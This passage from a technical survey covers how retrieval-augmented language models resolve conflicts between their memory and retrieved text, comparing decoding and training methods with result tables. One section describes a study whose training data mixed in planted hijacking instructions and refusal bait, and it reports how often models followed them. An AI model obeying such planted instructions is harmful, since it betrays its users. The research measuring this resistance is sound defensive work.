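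| α | Score of A | Score of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | A leads by 0.75 |
| 0 (ordinary decoding) | 0.5 | 1 | B leads by 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | B leads by 3 |

If these were the only two tokens, raising α from 0 to 1 would raise B's probability from 62% to 95%. B's logit exceeds A's by 0.5 + 2.5α, so A is more likely only if α is below −0.2. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts.

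CAD raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% on the name-swapped passages that Longpre and colleagues devised, where an answer counts as accurate if it gives the false name. It also raised accuracy from 23.8% to 34.0% on the original, true passages. This model was underusing its documents, and CAD was a sensible correction.

The same correction can harm a model that already gives documents enough weight. If the model's probabilities with the document already followed Bayes' rule, CAD with α at 1 would square the likelihood ratio, as if two independent sources had made the same report. In the earlier example, the 70% source's likelihood ratio would rise from 23 to over 500, enough to outweigh memory's odds of 40 to 1.

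Results from newer models fit this. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested CAD on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. It raised scores by 7.8 points on passages with false answers but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it made 7.1% of previously correct answers wrong. Their alternative compares the full prompt with two altered versions. One tells the model to ignore the passage instead of using it, and the other substitutes an unrelated passage. This method raised scores by 7.2 points on passages with false answers and 0.8 points on ordinary ones, and made 3.7% of previously correct answers wrong.

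It is therefore a better way to make a model follow a passage. But part of the 7.2-point gain comes from FaithEval, where a model scores points for agreeing with false claims, such as that wood is magnetic, so the gain doesn't mean the answers became more truthful.

### Adjusting the strength for each token

A fixed α changes the scores even when memory and the document agree. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) instead sets α separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities with and without the document. This measure is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. In the example with A and B it is about 0.21, so B leads by 1.0 instead of 3.

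They compared the methods on Llama 3 70B, using passages that contradicted the expected answer and passages rewritten to agree with the model's own answer:

| | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting passages | 51.6% | 79.6% | 62.8% |
| Agreeing passages | 88.2% | 64.0% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD avoided nearly all of CAD's damage on passages that agreed with the model's memory, but lost more than half of CAD's gain on passages that contradicted it. It also doesn't identify which source is right. A large divergence could mean that the document corrects an error in the model's memory or that the document itself is wrong, and AdaCAD increases the document's influence in both cases.

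Another method, COIECD, uses changes in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to identify conflicting tokens. Its paper, *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024), states that the model should prioritise the document on those tokens and rely more on memory elsewhere. The document still overrides memory by default, but more selectively. *CoCoA* (2025) describes blending the two distributions with a weight between 0 and 1, which could in principle favour memory.

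Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, classify all four methods, including CoCoA, as mostly pushing beyond the document's own probabilities. They prove that this cannot recover a correct answer from memory when the document favours a wrong one. In that case, the wrong token trails at α = −1 (memory alone) and leads at α = 0 (the document's own probabilities). Its lead grows linearly with α, so every positive α makes it larger. The models they tested correctly named Paris as the capital of France without a passage, but when given one claiming it was Lyon, they answered "Lyon" with ordinary decoding and with all four methods.

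Their alternative, Adaptive Regime Routing, allows α to be negative. At each token it compares the highest probability in each distribution. α is positive if the document's is higher and negative if memory's is higher. The divergence between the distributions sets the size of α, as in AdaCAD. In the running example, memory gives A 88% and the document gives B only 62%, so α is −0.21. A then wins by only 0.02, even though memory was fairly confident in it.

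Jiang and colleagues tested this on questions sorted by what each model already knew:

| Model | Only the text right: ordinary decoding | With routing | Only memory right: ordinary decoding | With routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5% | 75.0% | 4.5% | 33.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3% | 88.0% | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% | 85.8% | 1.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5% | 84.3% | 1.8% | 17.0% |

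Routing saved many correct memories that the other methods lost. Jiang and colleagues write that it did so without sacrificing corrections, but correction rates were 2 to 4 points lower for three of the four models. Qwen2.5 7B's score also fell from 60.4% to 48.4% on ordinary questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection of Google queries. Even the best model lost two-thirds of the answers it had known, so comparing two peak probabilities is a weak test of which source is right.

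#### Switching instead of blending

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, address a milder problem, in which text that doesn't answer the question still changes a correct answer. For example, a model correctly answers that the United States normalised relations with China on January 1, 1979, but changes its answer to 1978 when given a passage that mentions a major announcement in that year. They found this kind of error in GPT-5.2 as well as in small open models.

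The method uses the scores without the document when the two distributions are similar and memory clearly favours one token. Otherwise it uses the scores with the document if they clearly favour one token, and blends the two if they don't. Blending was needed for only 1% to 2% of tokens and removing it hardly changed the results, so choosing the right source for each token mattered far more than finding the right mixture.

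But the method protects memory only when the document barely changes the probabilities. A persuasive false passage changes them a lot, and the method then usually follows the passage. On 100 questions with misleading passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50% from memory, 29% with the passage and 31% with the method.

### CK-PLUG and Confidence Gain

CK-PLUG, which Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, changes a token's scores only if the retrieved text makes the model less certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

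$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Confidence Gain is the entropy without the text minus the entropy with it. In the running example, entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.96, so the Confidence Gain is −0.43. CK-PLUG treats a negative value as a sign of conflict and computes a new score for each leading token:

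$$s = \beta \log p_{\text{without}} + (1-\beta)\log\frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}$$

The paper calls this weight α, but it works differently from CAD's α. Decoding uses only the model's memory when β is 1 and only the change caused by the text when β is 0. At 0.5, the two memory terms cancel, and the tokens rank as they do in ordinary decoding.

An operator can set β by hand. In tests of Llama 3 8B on questions with false passages, changing β moved the share of answers that matched memory from 9.9% to 71.9%, counting only answers that matched either memory or the passage. Without CK-PLUG, the share was about 43%. Setting β by hand is useful when the operator knows how reliable the documents are. For example, a company could set it low for its staff handbook and high for the open web. But it doesn't help with a collection that mixes good and bad pages.

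For that case, CK-PLUG can set β automatically, as the entropy with the text divided by the sum of the entropies with and without it. In the example β is 0.64, which puts A ahead by 0.4. With the usual cutoff of zero, CK-PLUG intervenes only when the text has raised the entropy, so the automatic β is always above 0.5 and can only move the scores towards memory. This may prevent a harmful override, but it can't repair a failed update. If a false passage makes the model more certain, CK-PLUG doesn't change the scores.

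The gains in ordinary retrieval were small. *Parameters vs. Context* reports that automatic control raised Llama 3 8B from 45.2% to 46.5% on Natural Questions but lowered it from 86.4% to 86.1% on a fact-checking test. The largest gain was on the same test, where the older Llama 2 7B rose from 66.2% to 72.6%.

### TrustMargin and the choice between finished answers

TrustMargin lets the model finish both answers and then picks one:

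1. The model answers the question from memory.
2. A keyword search finds 20 Wikipedia passages, and the same model answers again with these in its input.
3. The model scores both answers in three settings: with the question alone, with the question and the passages, and with the passages alone. Each score is the average log-probability per token, so that a long answer isn't penalised for its length.
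4. The prior margin is the retrieved answer's score minus the remembered answer's score, using the question alone. A very negative value means that memory strongly prefers its own answer.
5. For each answer, the system subtracts the passages-only score from the score with both question and passages. The evidence-binding margin is this difference for the retrieved answer minus the same difference for the remembered one.
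6. The system adds the prior margin to half the evidence-binding margin. It uses the retrieved answer if the total is above −1.5 and keeps the remembered one otherwise.

The passages-only score accounts for names that seem likely only because the passages repeat them. If the passages mention Sydney 30 times, "Sydney" will score high whatever the question is. The evidence-binding margin measures only the support that depends on the question.

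Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Question only | Question and passages | Passages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer | −0.4 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Retrieved answer | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.3 |

The prior margin is −2.8 − (−0.4) = −2.4, so from memory alone, the retrieved answer is about 11 times less likely per token than the remembered one. Adding the question to the passages raises the retrieved answer's score by 0.8 and lowers the remembered answer's by 0.4, so the evidence-binding margin is 1.2. The total is −2.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = −1.8, so the system keeps the remembered answer.

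Now suppose the retrieved answer were much less likely given the passages alone, with a score of −2.5 instead of −1.3. The question then accounts for more of that answer's support, and the evidence-binding margin doubles to 2.4. The total becomes −2.4 + 0.5 × 2.4 = −1.2, so the retrieved answer wins.

A threshold of −1.5 is more lenient towards retrieval than zero would be, although Xu and colleagues call it conservative. If the evidence-binding margin is zero, the model still gives the retrieved answer unless that answer is at least 4.5 times less likely per token than the remembered one, given the question alone. Some leniency is reasonable because the model chose the remembered answer without seeing the evidence, and will usually prefer it under the same conditions.

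The results below are average F1 scores over the two sets of questions. Perfect selection means always picking the better of the two answers.

| Model | Memory only | Always retrieved | TrustMargin | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.82 | 26.20 | 28.95 | 37.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.55 | 27.73 | 35.51 | 42.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.25 | 36.28 | 42.61 | 50.23 |

With the 8B model, TrustMargin closed 41% of the gap between always using the better single source and choosing perfectly between the two. When the two answers differed in quality, it kept the remembered answer in 60% of the cases where that answer was better and 24% of the cases where it was worse. The ratio of these rates is about 2.5, well above the 1.4 needed to beat overriding by default in the earlier 100-question example. However, "better" here means a higher F1, not necessarily a fully correct answer.

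Both margins helped the 8B model, whose score fell by 3.6 points without the prior margin and by 2.2 points without the evidence-binding margin. When Xu and colleagues replaced many of the passages with random ones, TrustMargin chose the retrieved answer less often, as it should.

But random passages are a much easier test than false ones. The evidence-binding margin measures whether the passages support an answer to the question asked, not whether they are true. A hoax page about the exact event in the question could score very well, leaving only the prior margin to prevent an override.

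The largest model also had only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model would probably use the retrieved passages better. Keyword search can miss relevant pages that use different words, so a better retriever would make the retrieved answers more reliable and might require a different threshold. The experiment shows that a small model's own probabilities can help decide which answer to keep, but it doesn't show how much a current leading model would gain.

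### Comparing the sources in words

Companies that sell access to their models often return only text, without the token scores these methods need. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) therefore has the model compare the sources in writing. The model first writes either a short passage from memory or a statement that it has nothing reliable to add. It then receives this passage and the retrieved ones, each labelled by origin, groups those that agree, and sets aside any that are irrelevant. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and picks the one it judges most reliable.

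When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model writes a passage naming Zachary Levi, but four retrieved pages name Jason Lee. The model assigns 95% confidence to the group of passages naming Lee and 25% to Levi's, and correctly answers Jason Lee.

Wang and colleagues used real Google results for about 1,000 questions, with ten passages per question. The earlier finding that memory and the retrieved text were each right about half the time when they disagreed came from these questions.

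| Model | Memory only | Ordinary retrieval | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 40.2% | 48.3% | 51.3% |

With Claude, Wang and colleagues' method picked the correct answer in about 80% of the conflicts. Self-Route, which switches between answering with and without the retrieved passages, scored 58.1% with Claude and 51.2% with Mistral-Nemo. The written comparison therefore improved on Self-Route by 3.6 points with Claude, the stronger model, and by almost nothing with Mistral-Nemo. This fits Wang and colleagues' warning that the method needs a model that reasons well.

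In a worst-case test where none of the retrieved passages were helpful, ordinary retrieval lowered Claude's accuracy by more than 50 points, while Astute RAG kept it close to what Claude scored from memory alone.

But the written comparison can count the same evidence several times. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the criteria for the final choice include how often a claim appears and whether other sources confirm it. These criteria worked for Jason Lee, but four reprints of a hoax would also look like confirmation. The method labels passages as remembered or retrieved, but these labels don't show whether several retrieved pages share one origin.

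These models date from 2024, and newer ones may gain less. The similar CLEAR procedure barely improved on o3-mini's memory on medical questions.

### Confidence, cost and two wrong answers

All of these methods depend on the model's confidence in some form. Routing compares peak probabilities, CK-PLUG compares entropies, TrustMargin compares likelihoods, and Astute RAG asks the model to judge reliability. But a model can be very confident in a common misconception or in the name of an officeholder who has since been replaced. The formulas in the first three methods do not include a page's date or publisher. Astute RAG could consider the date and publisher if they appear in the passages, but a model that misjudges its own memory can misjudge them too.

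The extra computation varies widely. In the formula for CAD given in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023), the second run repeats the question and the answer so far but not the document. With a 2,000-token document, a 20-token question and 10 tokens of answer, that adds about 1.5%. With a short document and a long answer, it could nearly double the computation. TrustMargin took 4.6 seconds per question with the 8B model, compared with 1.0 for ordinary retrieval, because it generates two answers and then scores each three times. Wang and colleagues report that Astute RAG adds less than 5% to the computation.

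When both answers are wrong, TrustMargin has to return one of them. Astute RAG corrected some of these cases, apparently by combining partly correct information from the two sources. Searching again or declining to answer would be more dependable, but the system would have to detect that neither answer is good enough, which choosing the better of the two doesn't test.

Even with these weaknesses, the methods are a stronger baseline than ordinary retrieval for judging changes to a model's weights or architecture. On Xu and colleagues' questions, a retrained 8B model would have to beat 42.6, rather than 36.3, to justify the training on accuracy alone. The training could also be worthwhile if the model matched that score in much less than 4.6 seconds.

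## Training a model to trust evidence selectively

Training can teach a model to choose between its memory and retrieved text, so that it needs no second answer or selection rule when it answers a question. But training rewards any habit that produces the right answers on the training examples, and a crude habit may do that as well as good judgement does.

### What one-sided examples teach

Suppose every training example pairs a question the model can already answer with a false passage, and the target is the true answer. The model can do well either by learning to spot falsehoods or by learning to ignore all passages. The examples don't favour the first, and the second is probably easier to learn. If instead every passage is counterfactual and the target is the passage's answer, copying the passage is always correct, so the model learns to copy any text.

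In the earlier 100-question example, the score was $75 + 13h - 18f$, where $h$ is the share of correct memories that a system keeps and $f$ is the share of wrong memories it keeps. Ignoring all retrieved text sets both to 1, and always deferring to it sets both to 0. Training only on examples with misleading text raises $h$ but does not limit $f$.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately trained models to defer to the supplied text. They swapped names in passages, as Longpre and colleagues had done, then rewarded responses that gave the swapped-in name and penalized those that contained the original, true answer. With the altered passage about the gates of heaven, a model would be rewarded for naming Mary Quant and penalized for naming Saint Peter. They call a model trustworthy if it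 answers from the supplied text and disregards memory. That makes sense for a staff handbook, but the reward does not measure whether an answer is true.

Ordinary training can also make a model rely less on the supplied text. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites earlier research in which instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that makes a model follow requests, had this effect when the text conflicted with what the model already knew.

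The clearest case of a model learning to distrust all added text comes from Sun and colleagues, who built the MIST benchmark. They trained Llama 3.2 3B only to resist misleading text. Its accuracy with misleading text rose from 54.4% to 63.3%, but its accuracy with correct text fell from 78.5% to 56.4%. The trained model scored 70.9% with no added text, so correct text made it less accurate. Of the 709 questions it answered correctly without text, it must have gotten at least 145 wrong when the text supported the correct answer, so it had apparently learned to avoid whatever answer the text proposed. The same training did much less damage to Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy with correct text fell from 98.1% to 95.4%.

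### Early training on imperfect passages

In 2023 Ori Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. About 1,000 examples were enough to make a model robust to irrelevant passages while still benefiting from relevant ones. Learning to disregard irrelevant text does not help a model reject a passage that is relevant but false.

RAFT, short for retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, followed in 2024. It prepares a model for one collection of documents, such as a set of software manuals. Most training questions come with the document that contains the answer and several distractors. The rest come with only distractors, so the model has to memorize those answers. The target answers include step-by-step reasoning and quotes from the relevant document. This training makes the model better at finding the right passage, but it assumes that the collection is correct.

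Self-RAG, also from 2023, added reflection tokens, which the model generates as it writes. One kind marks whether to retrieve. Others grade whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence just written, and whether the answer is useful. A separate critic model inserted these tokens into the training text, and the main model learned to produce them itself. The support token measures faithfulness to the passage, so a sentence copied from the WKNA49 hoax would get the top grade.

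Sun and colleagues see Yoran's work and Self-RAG as similar in spirit to their own, but point out that such research varies retrieval quality from one question to the next. Later training methods keep the question fixed and change only the text, and many also show the model which wrong answer to avoid.

### Learning from a preferred and a rejected answer

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model a good answer and raises its probability. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses two answers to the same prompt $z$: a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected one $r^-$. A frozen copy of the model from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as the reference. For each response, DPO measures how far training has moved its log-probability:

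$$s(r) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid z)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss for the pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(r^+) - s(r^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Before training, both scores are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 15. The difference in scores is then $0.1 \times 20 = 2$, and the loss falls to 0.13. The factor that scales the pair's gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong.

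The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's score falls more. The formula also contains nothing about truth or documents, so the preference pairs alone determine whether the model learns to defer to documents, distrust them or do something better.

### SCOPE

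SCOPE, which Sun and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps the standard DPO loss and changes only what goes into it:

1. Take 5,000 questions that are not in MIST and write each in MIST's four versions, with no added text or with misleading, correct or irrelevant text.
2. Run the untrained model and look for questions that it answers correctly with no added text and wrongly with misleading text.
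3. Take the model's own wrong response as the rejected one and its own correct response as the preferred one. Both include the full reasoning.
4. Attach this single pair to all four versions of the prompt.
5. Train with DPO, drawing a quarter of the examples from each version.

One question from MIST asks for the fuel cost of a round trip to a town 200 km away, in a car that uses 6 litres per 100 km, with fuel at $2 a litre. The correct answer is $48, but an answer key gives 24, the cost of driving one way. In the training pair for this question, the preferred response works out 48 and the rejected one ends with 24. Training favours the preferred response whether the prompt contains the false key, a correct key, a note that the key is blank, or no mention of a key.

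The search produced 1,393 usable questions for Qwen3-4B and 2,360 for Llama 3.2 3B. Sun and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter for each model, and most runs took about three hours on eight GPUs. They compared SCOPE with four alternatives. SC2W is the share of correct answers that become wrong when the model is given misleading text, and the other columns give accuracy.

| | Qwen: SC2W | No text | Correct text | Llama: SC2W | No text | Correct text |
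|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.0% | 94.5% | 98.1% | 31.5% | 69.5% | 78.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.3% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 21.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.4% | 93.4% | 96.7% | 20.4% | 67.5% | 73.5% |
| DPO on misleading text only | 19.1% | 91.7% | 95.4% | 23.3% | 70.9% | 56.4% |
| Training on the model's own current outputs | 20.1% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 34.1% | 63.0% | 73.7% |
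| SCOPE | 16.3% | 95.0% | 98.1% | 20.6% | 72.0% | 80.0% |

SCOPE more than halved SC2W on Qwen and cut it by about a third on Llama. Warning the model that outside text may be unreliable achieved most of the same reduction without any training. But SCOPE did not worsen the other results, while every alternative lowered accuracy with correct text on both models. Some of the margins are small, and each method had only one training run, so the difference between 16.3% and 17.4% may well be chance. On Llama with correct text, SCOPE's 6.5-point lead over supervised fine-tuning is less likely to be chance.

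The models remained vulnerable to misleading retrieved documents after training. The share of answers they had known but that a false document overturned (SC2W) fell from 52.0% to 24.7% on Qwen and from 45.1% to 29.9% on Llama.

Sun and colleagues also unbalanced the data to see which parts mattered. Without the correct-text pairs, Qwen reached its lowest SC2W, 15.7%, but lost 1.5 points with correct text and 1.9 with no text, so ranking the variants by SC2W alone would have favored a worse model. Mismatching the pairs hurt resistance more, raising SC2W to 23.6%.

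The researchers tested transfer on 300 questions from each of three other collections: arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, arithmetic problems with altered wording, and questions in which the user states a belief. Qwen gained 1.4, 3.3 and 3.3 points respectively, and Llama gained 10.0, 2.0 and 0.3. These gains show that the training did more than fit MIST's format. However, none of the three collections includes the usual conflict in retrieval, in which a document contradicts a fact the model remembers.

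#### Whether SCOPE teaches updating

SCOPE selects questions that the model answers correctly on its own. On those questions, a model that ignored all added text would give the preferred answer in every version, including the one with correct text. Sun and colleagues argue that the correct-text pairs penalise blanket distrust. These pairs do penalise a model that contradicts what it reads, like the Llama trained only on misleading text, but they do not penalise one that ignores what it reads. To penalise that model, the training also needs questions on which the model's own answer is wrong and the text is right.

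The training data may still include some questions on which the model's memory failed. When a model had no usable correct response of its own, Sun and colleagues obtained one by adding a private note to the prompt, then left the note out of the training data. They did this for 82 of Qwen's 1,393 questions (6%) and 887 of Llama's 2,360 (38%). These percentages are upper limits on the share of questions on which memory failed, because some of the original responses may have been badly formed rather than wrong.

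The results suggest that SCOPE preserved the models' ability to update on correct text but did not improve it. The untrained Llama was wrong on 305 MIST questions with no text and on 215 with correct text, so correct text fixed at least 90 of the 305 errors (30%). After SCOPE, it fixed at least 80 of 280 (29%). For Qwen, the minimum went from 36 of 55 (65%) to 31 of 50 (62%). Because these figures are minimums, the true rates could have risen or fallen.

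### Examples in both directions

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, had already built a training set that included both kinds of error. Their goal, which they call situated faithfulness, is for a model to answer correctly whether the supplied text is right or wrong. They tested every question twice, once with a true document and once with a false one, and averaged the two accuracies. Some of the false documents were real Reddit posts containing factual mistakes.

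Researchers compared three ways to make a model trust evidence selectively. Under a confidence rule, the model writes one answer from memory and one from the document, and the system keeps the answer from memory if the model's confidence in it passes a threshold. In self-guided reasoning, the prompt includes a warning that the document may be wrong, and the model decides which source to believe. The third method trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) to improve that reasoning.

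Huang and colleagues built the training pairs from the model's own responses. When the model remembered the wrong answer, they gave it a true document and asked it to explain why the document was right. That explanation became the preferred response. They then told the model, falsely, that the document was wrong, and its explanation of why became the rejected response. When the model remembered the right answer and the document was false, the preferred response explained why the document was wrong, and the rejected one explained why it was right. A model can't satisfy both sets of pairs by always trusting its memory or always trusting the document.

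| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document simply added to the prompt | 53.9% | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| Best confidence rule | 74.3% | 66.9% | 58.7% |
| Best self-guided reasoning | 78.1% | 69.5% | 55.7% |
| Reasoning after DPO | not trained | not trained | 62.4% |

The two stronger models did better by reasoning than with a rule. The weaker one did better with a rule until it was trained, after which it did better by reasoning. In one example, the question was which city a mayor had led for 21 years. The untrained Llama correctly recalled that Richard Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but still accepted a document that named Philadelphia. After training, it kept Chicago as its answer.

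Llama learned better from its own explanations than from GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's reasoning relies on facts that Llama doesn't have, so imitating it makes Llama more likely to invent them. Replacing DPO with supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 5.5 points on average, and dropping the written reasoning lowered them by 7.5.

Averaged over the six sets of questions, training raised the accuracy of Llama's step-by-step reasoning from 79.5% to 82.5% with true documents and from 27.5% to 42.3% with false ones. When Llama simply received the document and answered, it scored 91.8% with true documents and 10.2% with false ones. The trained model was about 9 points less accurate than this with true documents and 32 points more accurate with false ones, so its overall accuracy is higher only if more than about 23% of the documents are false, and in this test half were.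 The largest loss was on FreshQA, where accuracy with true documents fell from 91.3% to 70.0%. Many FreshQA questions have answers that change over time, and accepting new text matters most for those questions.

#### Sorting the examples by which source is right

Huang, Sun and colleagues describe a more recent method, TRACE, in a September 2026 paper that shares the title *Parameters vs. Context* with the CK-PLUG paper. They label each training question by whether the model's memory, the retrieved text or both support the right answer, and drop questions where neither does. They explicitly train the model to update its answer when only the text is right and to resist the text when only its memory is right.

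The wrong answers come from a debate in which the model generates an answer, a larger model criticises it, and a third model decides when to stop. Training then makes the right answers from the debate more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The researchers run the debate only when preparing the data, so the finished model answers in one pass.

The averages below cover three sets of ConFiQA questions, for Qwen2.5 7B:

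| | True passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| No passage supplied | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 68.8% | 10.9% |
| CK-PLUG (no training) | 70.0% | 9.2% |
| Astute RAG (no training) | 69.7% | 10.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.8% | 22.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 78.3% | 24.2% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% |
| TRACE | 89.6% | 41.4% |

Every trained version beat both untrained methods in both columns. But TRACE's 41.4% is too high to come from preserved memory alone, because the untrained model answered only 28.0% of the questions correctly with no passage to mislead it. TRACE may also have learned facts that recur across ConFiQA questions, or learned to recognise how the benchmark's passages have been altered.

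Part of TRACE's gain comes from completing answers rather than from choosing a source. The test requires an exact match, and some fine-tuned models stopped too soon, writing "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom". TRACE penalizes stopping early, and removing that penalty lowered the average score by 4.1 points, compared with 2.8 points for removing the debate. TRACE was weaker when useful passages were mixed with distracting ones. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.2% with TRACE and 37.1% with Knowledgeable-R1.

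### The share of false text seen in training

Even a training set with both kinds of example contains them in some proportion, and a model can learn that proportion. In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of changing this proportion. They gave models about twenty passages per question and varied how many were bad, with bad passages containing fake news, false facts, hate speech or private data.

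They describe the untrained models with a formula adapted from the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists use for how animals learn to associate signals. If $V_i$ is the probability that the answer draws on passages of type $i$, one more passage of that type changes it by

$$\Delta V_i \propto 1 - V_i$$

One more passage of a given type adds the most influence when that type has little so far, so the first false passage does the most damage. Results for Qwen2, a small open model, fit this pattern well. Its response-quality score fell from 74.1 to 61.9 when 5% of the passages were bad, and then only to 47.8 as the share rose to 95%.

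Ordinary fine-tuning worked when the test had the same share of bad passages as the training data. At other shares it helped less, and some fine-tuned models did worse than models that hadn't been fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting. Training on several shares helped, but the improvement didn't extend to the full range of shares.

From a Bayesian point of view, a model is right to learn how often passages are false, because that share is the prior probability that the next one is false. But the share may differ between the training set and the documents the model later retrieves. Suppose half the training passages were false, and the model then retrieves a passage with features three times as common in false passages as in true ones. With a 50% prior, the passage is 75% likely to be false. If it comes from a staff handbook where 2% of passages are false, it is only about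 6% likely to be false, and a model that still used the 50% prior would reject a passage it should accept.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, RW-Steering, trains the model to write a judgement of every passage and then its answer in one output. Because the model may miss some bad passages, they add training examples with at most three bad passages, in varying positions and among varying numbers of good ones. With this training, Qwen2's score stayed between 74.1 and 78.2 at every share of bad passages from 0% to 95%. Deleting the passages the model judged bad, without further training, worked almost as well when few were bad, but the score fell to 55.5 at 95%.

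Such a flat curve suggests the model was judging each passage individually rather than relying on a learned share. But the task may have been easy, because the bad passages came from a handful of existing datasets, each with its own style, and half of the score measures whether bad content stays out of the answer. A hoax written like a news report would offer fewer stylistic clues.

Another way to handle the share is to make it a setting. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that existing methods decide which source to trust before they see the question. It proposes a selector with an explicit prior for how likely the supplied text is to be right. This prior shifts the log-odds between the text and the model's own knowledge. An operator could set it for each collection without retraining the model, as with CK-PLUG's β.

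### Rewards instead of model answers

Reinforcement learning needs no written responses to imitate. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the score of each attempt becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts earn a reward of +1 and the other six earn −1, the successful attempts get an advantage of about 1.7 and the failed ones about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

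In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (July 2026) applied a variant of this to search results that mix good and bad text. They built 1,300 training examples from questions that require several facts. Each example included the evidence needed for the answer, plus planted text, such as a wrong summary, outdated information, bait to make the model refuse, or an instruction meant to hijack it. An attempt scored −1 if it adopted the planted text or skipped the search, +1 if it was correct and complete without adopting any planted text, and 0 otherwise. Very long answers lost points.

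Training only slightly raised the share of answers that met every condition. On 325 test questions, it rose from 22.5% to 25.5% with a reward based on matching phrases, and to 26.5% with a reward scored by another language model. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The trained models were also no better at resisting planted instructions. They followed 18 and 16 of 275, compared with 14 before training.

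The low success rates partly reflect strict scoring. The untrained model gave a correct and complete answer 85% of the time, but most of those answers failed because a forbidden phrase appeared somewhere in the response. The check included the model's reasoning, where a model might well mention a false claim to reject it. The scorer excused such a mention only if it found a word of denial nearby. The experiment is also a weak test of memory, because the supplied text always contained the evidence for the right answer. A model could succeed by picking the right passage without knowing anything about the subject.

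#### When every attempt fails

If all attempts at a question fail, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from it. A training set can therefore contain equal numbers of two kinds of conflict and still teach mostly one of them. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, examined this with conflicts among passages and conflicts between passages and memory. The scores below are F1, for Qwen2.5 7B on a benchmark called ConflictBank:

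| | Passages disagree | Passages and memory disagree |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on both kinds together | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| Passage conflicts first, memory conflicts second | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Memory conflicts first, passage conflicts second | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 |

A retrieved passage can conflict with the model's memory or with another passage. Training a model on one kind of conflict and then the other made it partly forget how to handle the first. Knowledgeable-R1, which compares several ways of answering during training so that the model learns when to fall back on memory, gained 4 points on conflicts with memory but lost almost as many on conflicts between passages.

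ReCon tracks the average size of the advantages for each kind of conflict. When one kind falls behind, ReCon returns to questions on which every attempt failed, picks a promising failure, and restarts it from a point where the model's uncertainty jumped. The extra attempts weren't enough by themselves, because the score on memory conflicts stayed at 74.2 when Ma and colleagues spread them over both kinds without checking which was behind. The method also requires each training question to be labeled with the kind of conflict it contains. Researchers who build the conflicts can supply these labels, but a company with logs of real searches usually can't.

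### Rewarding the decision to search

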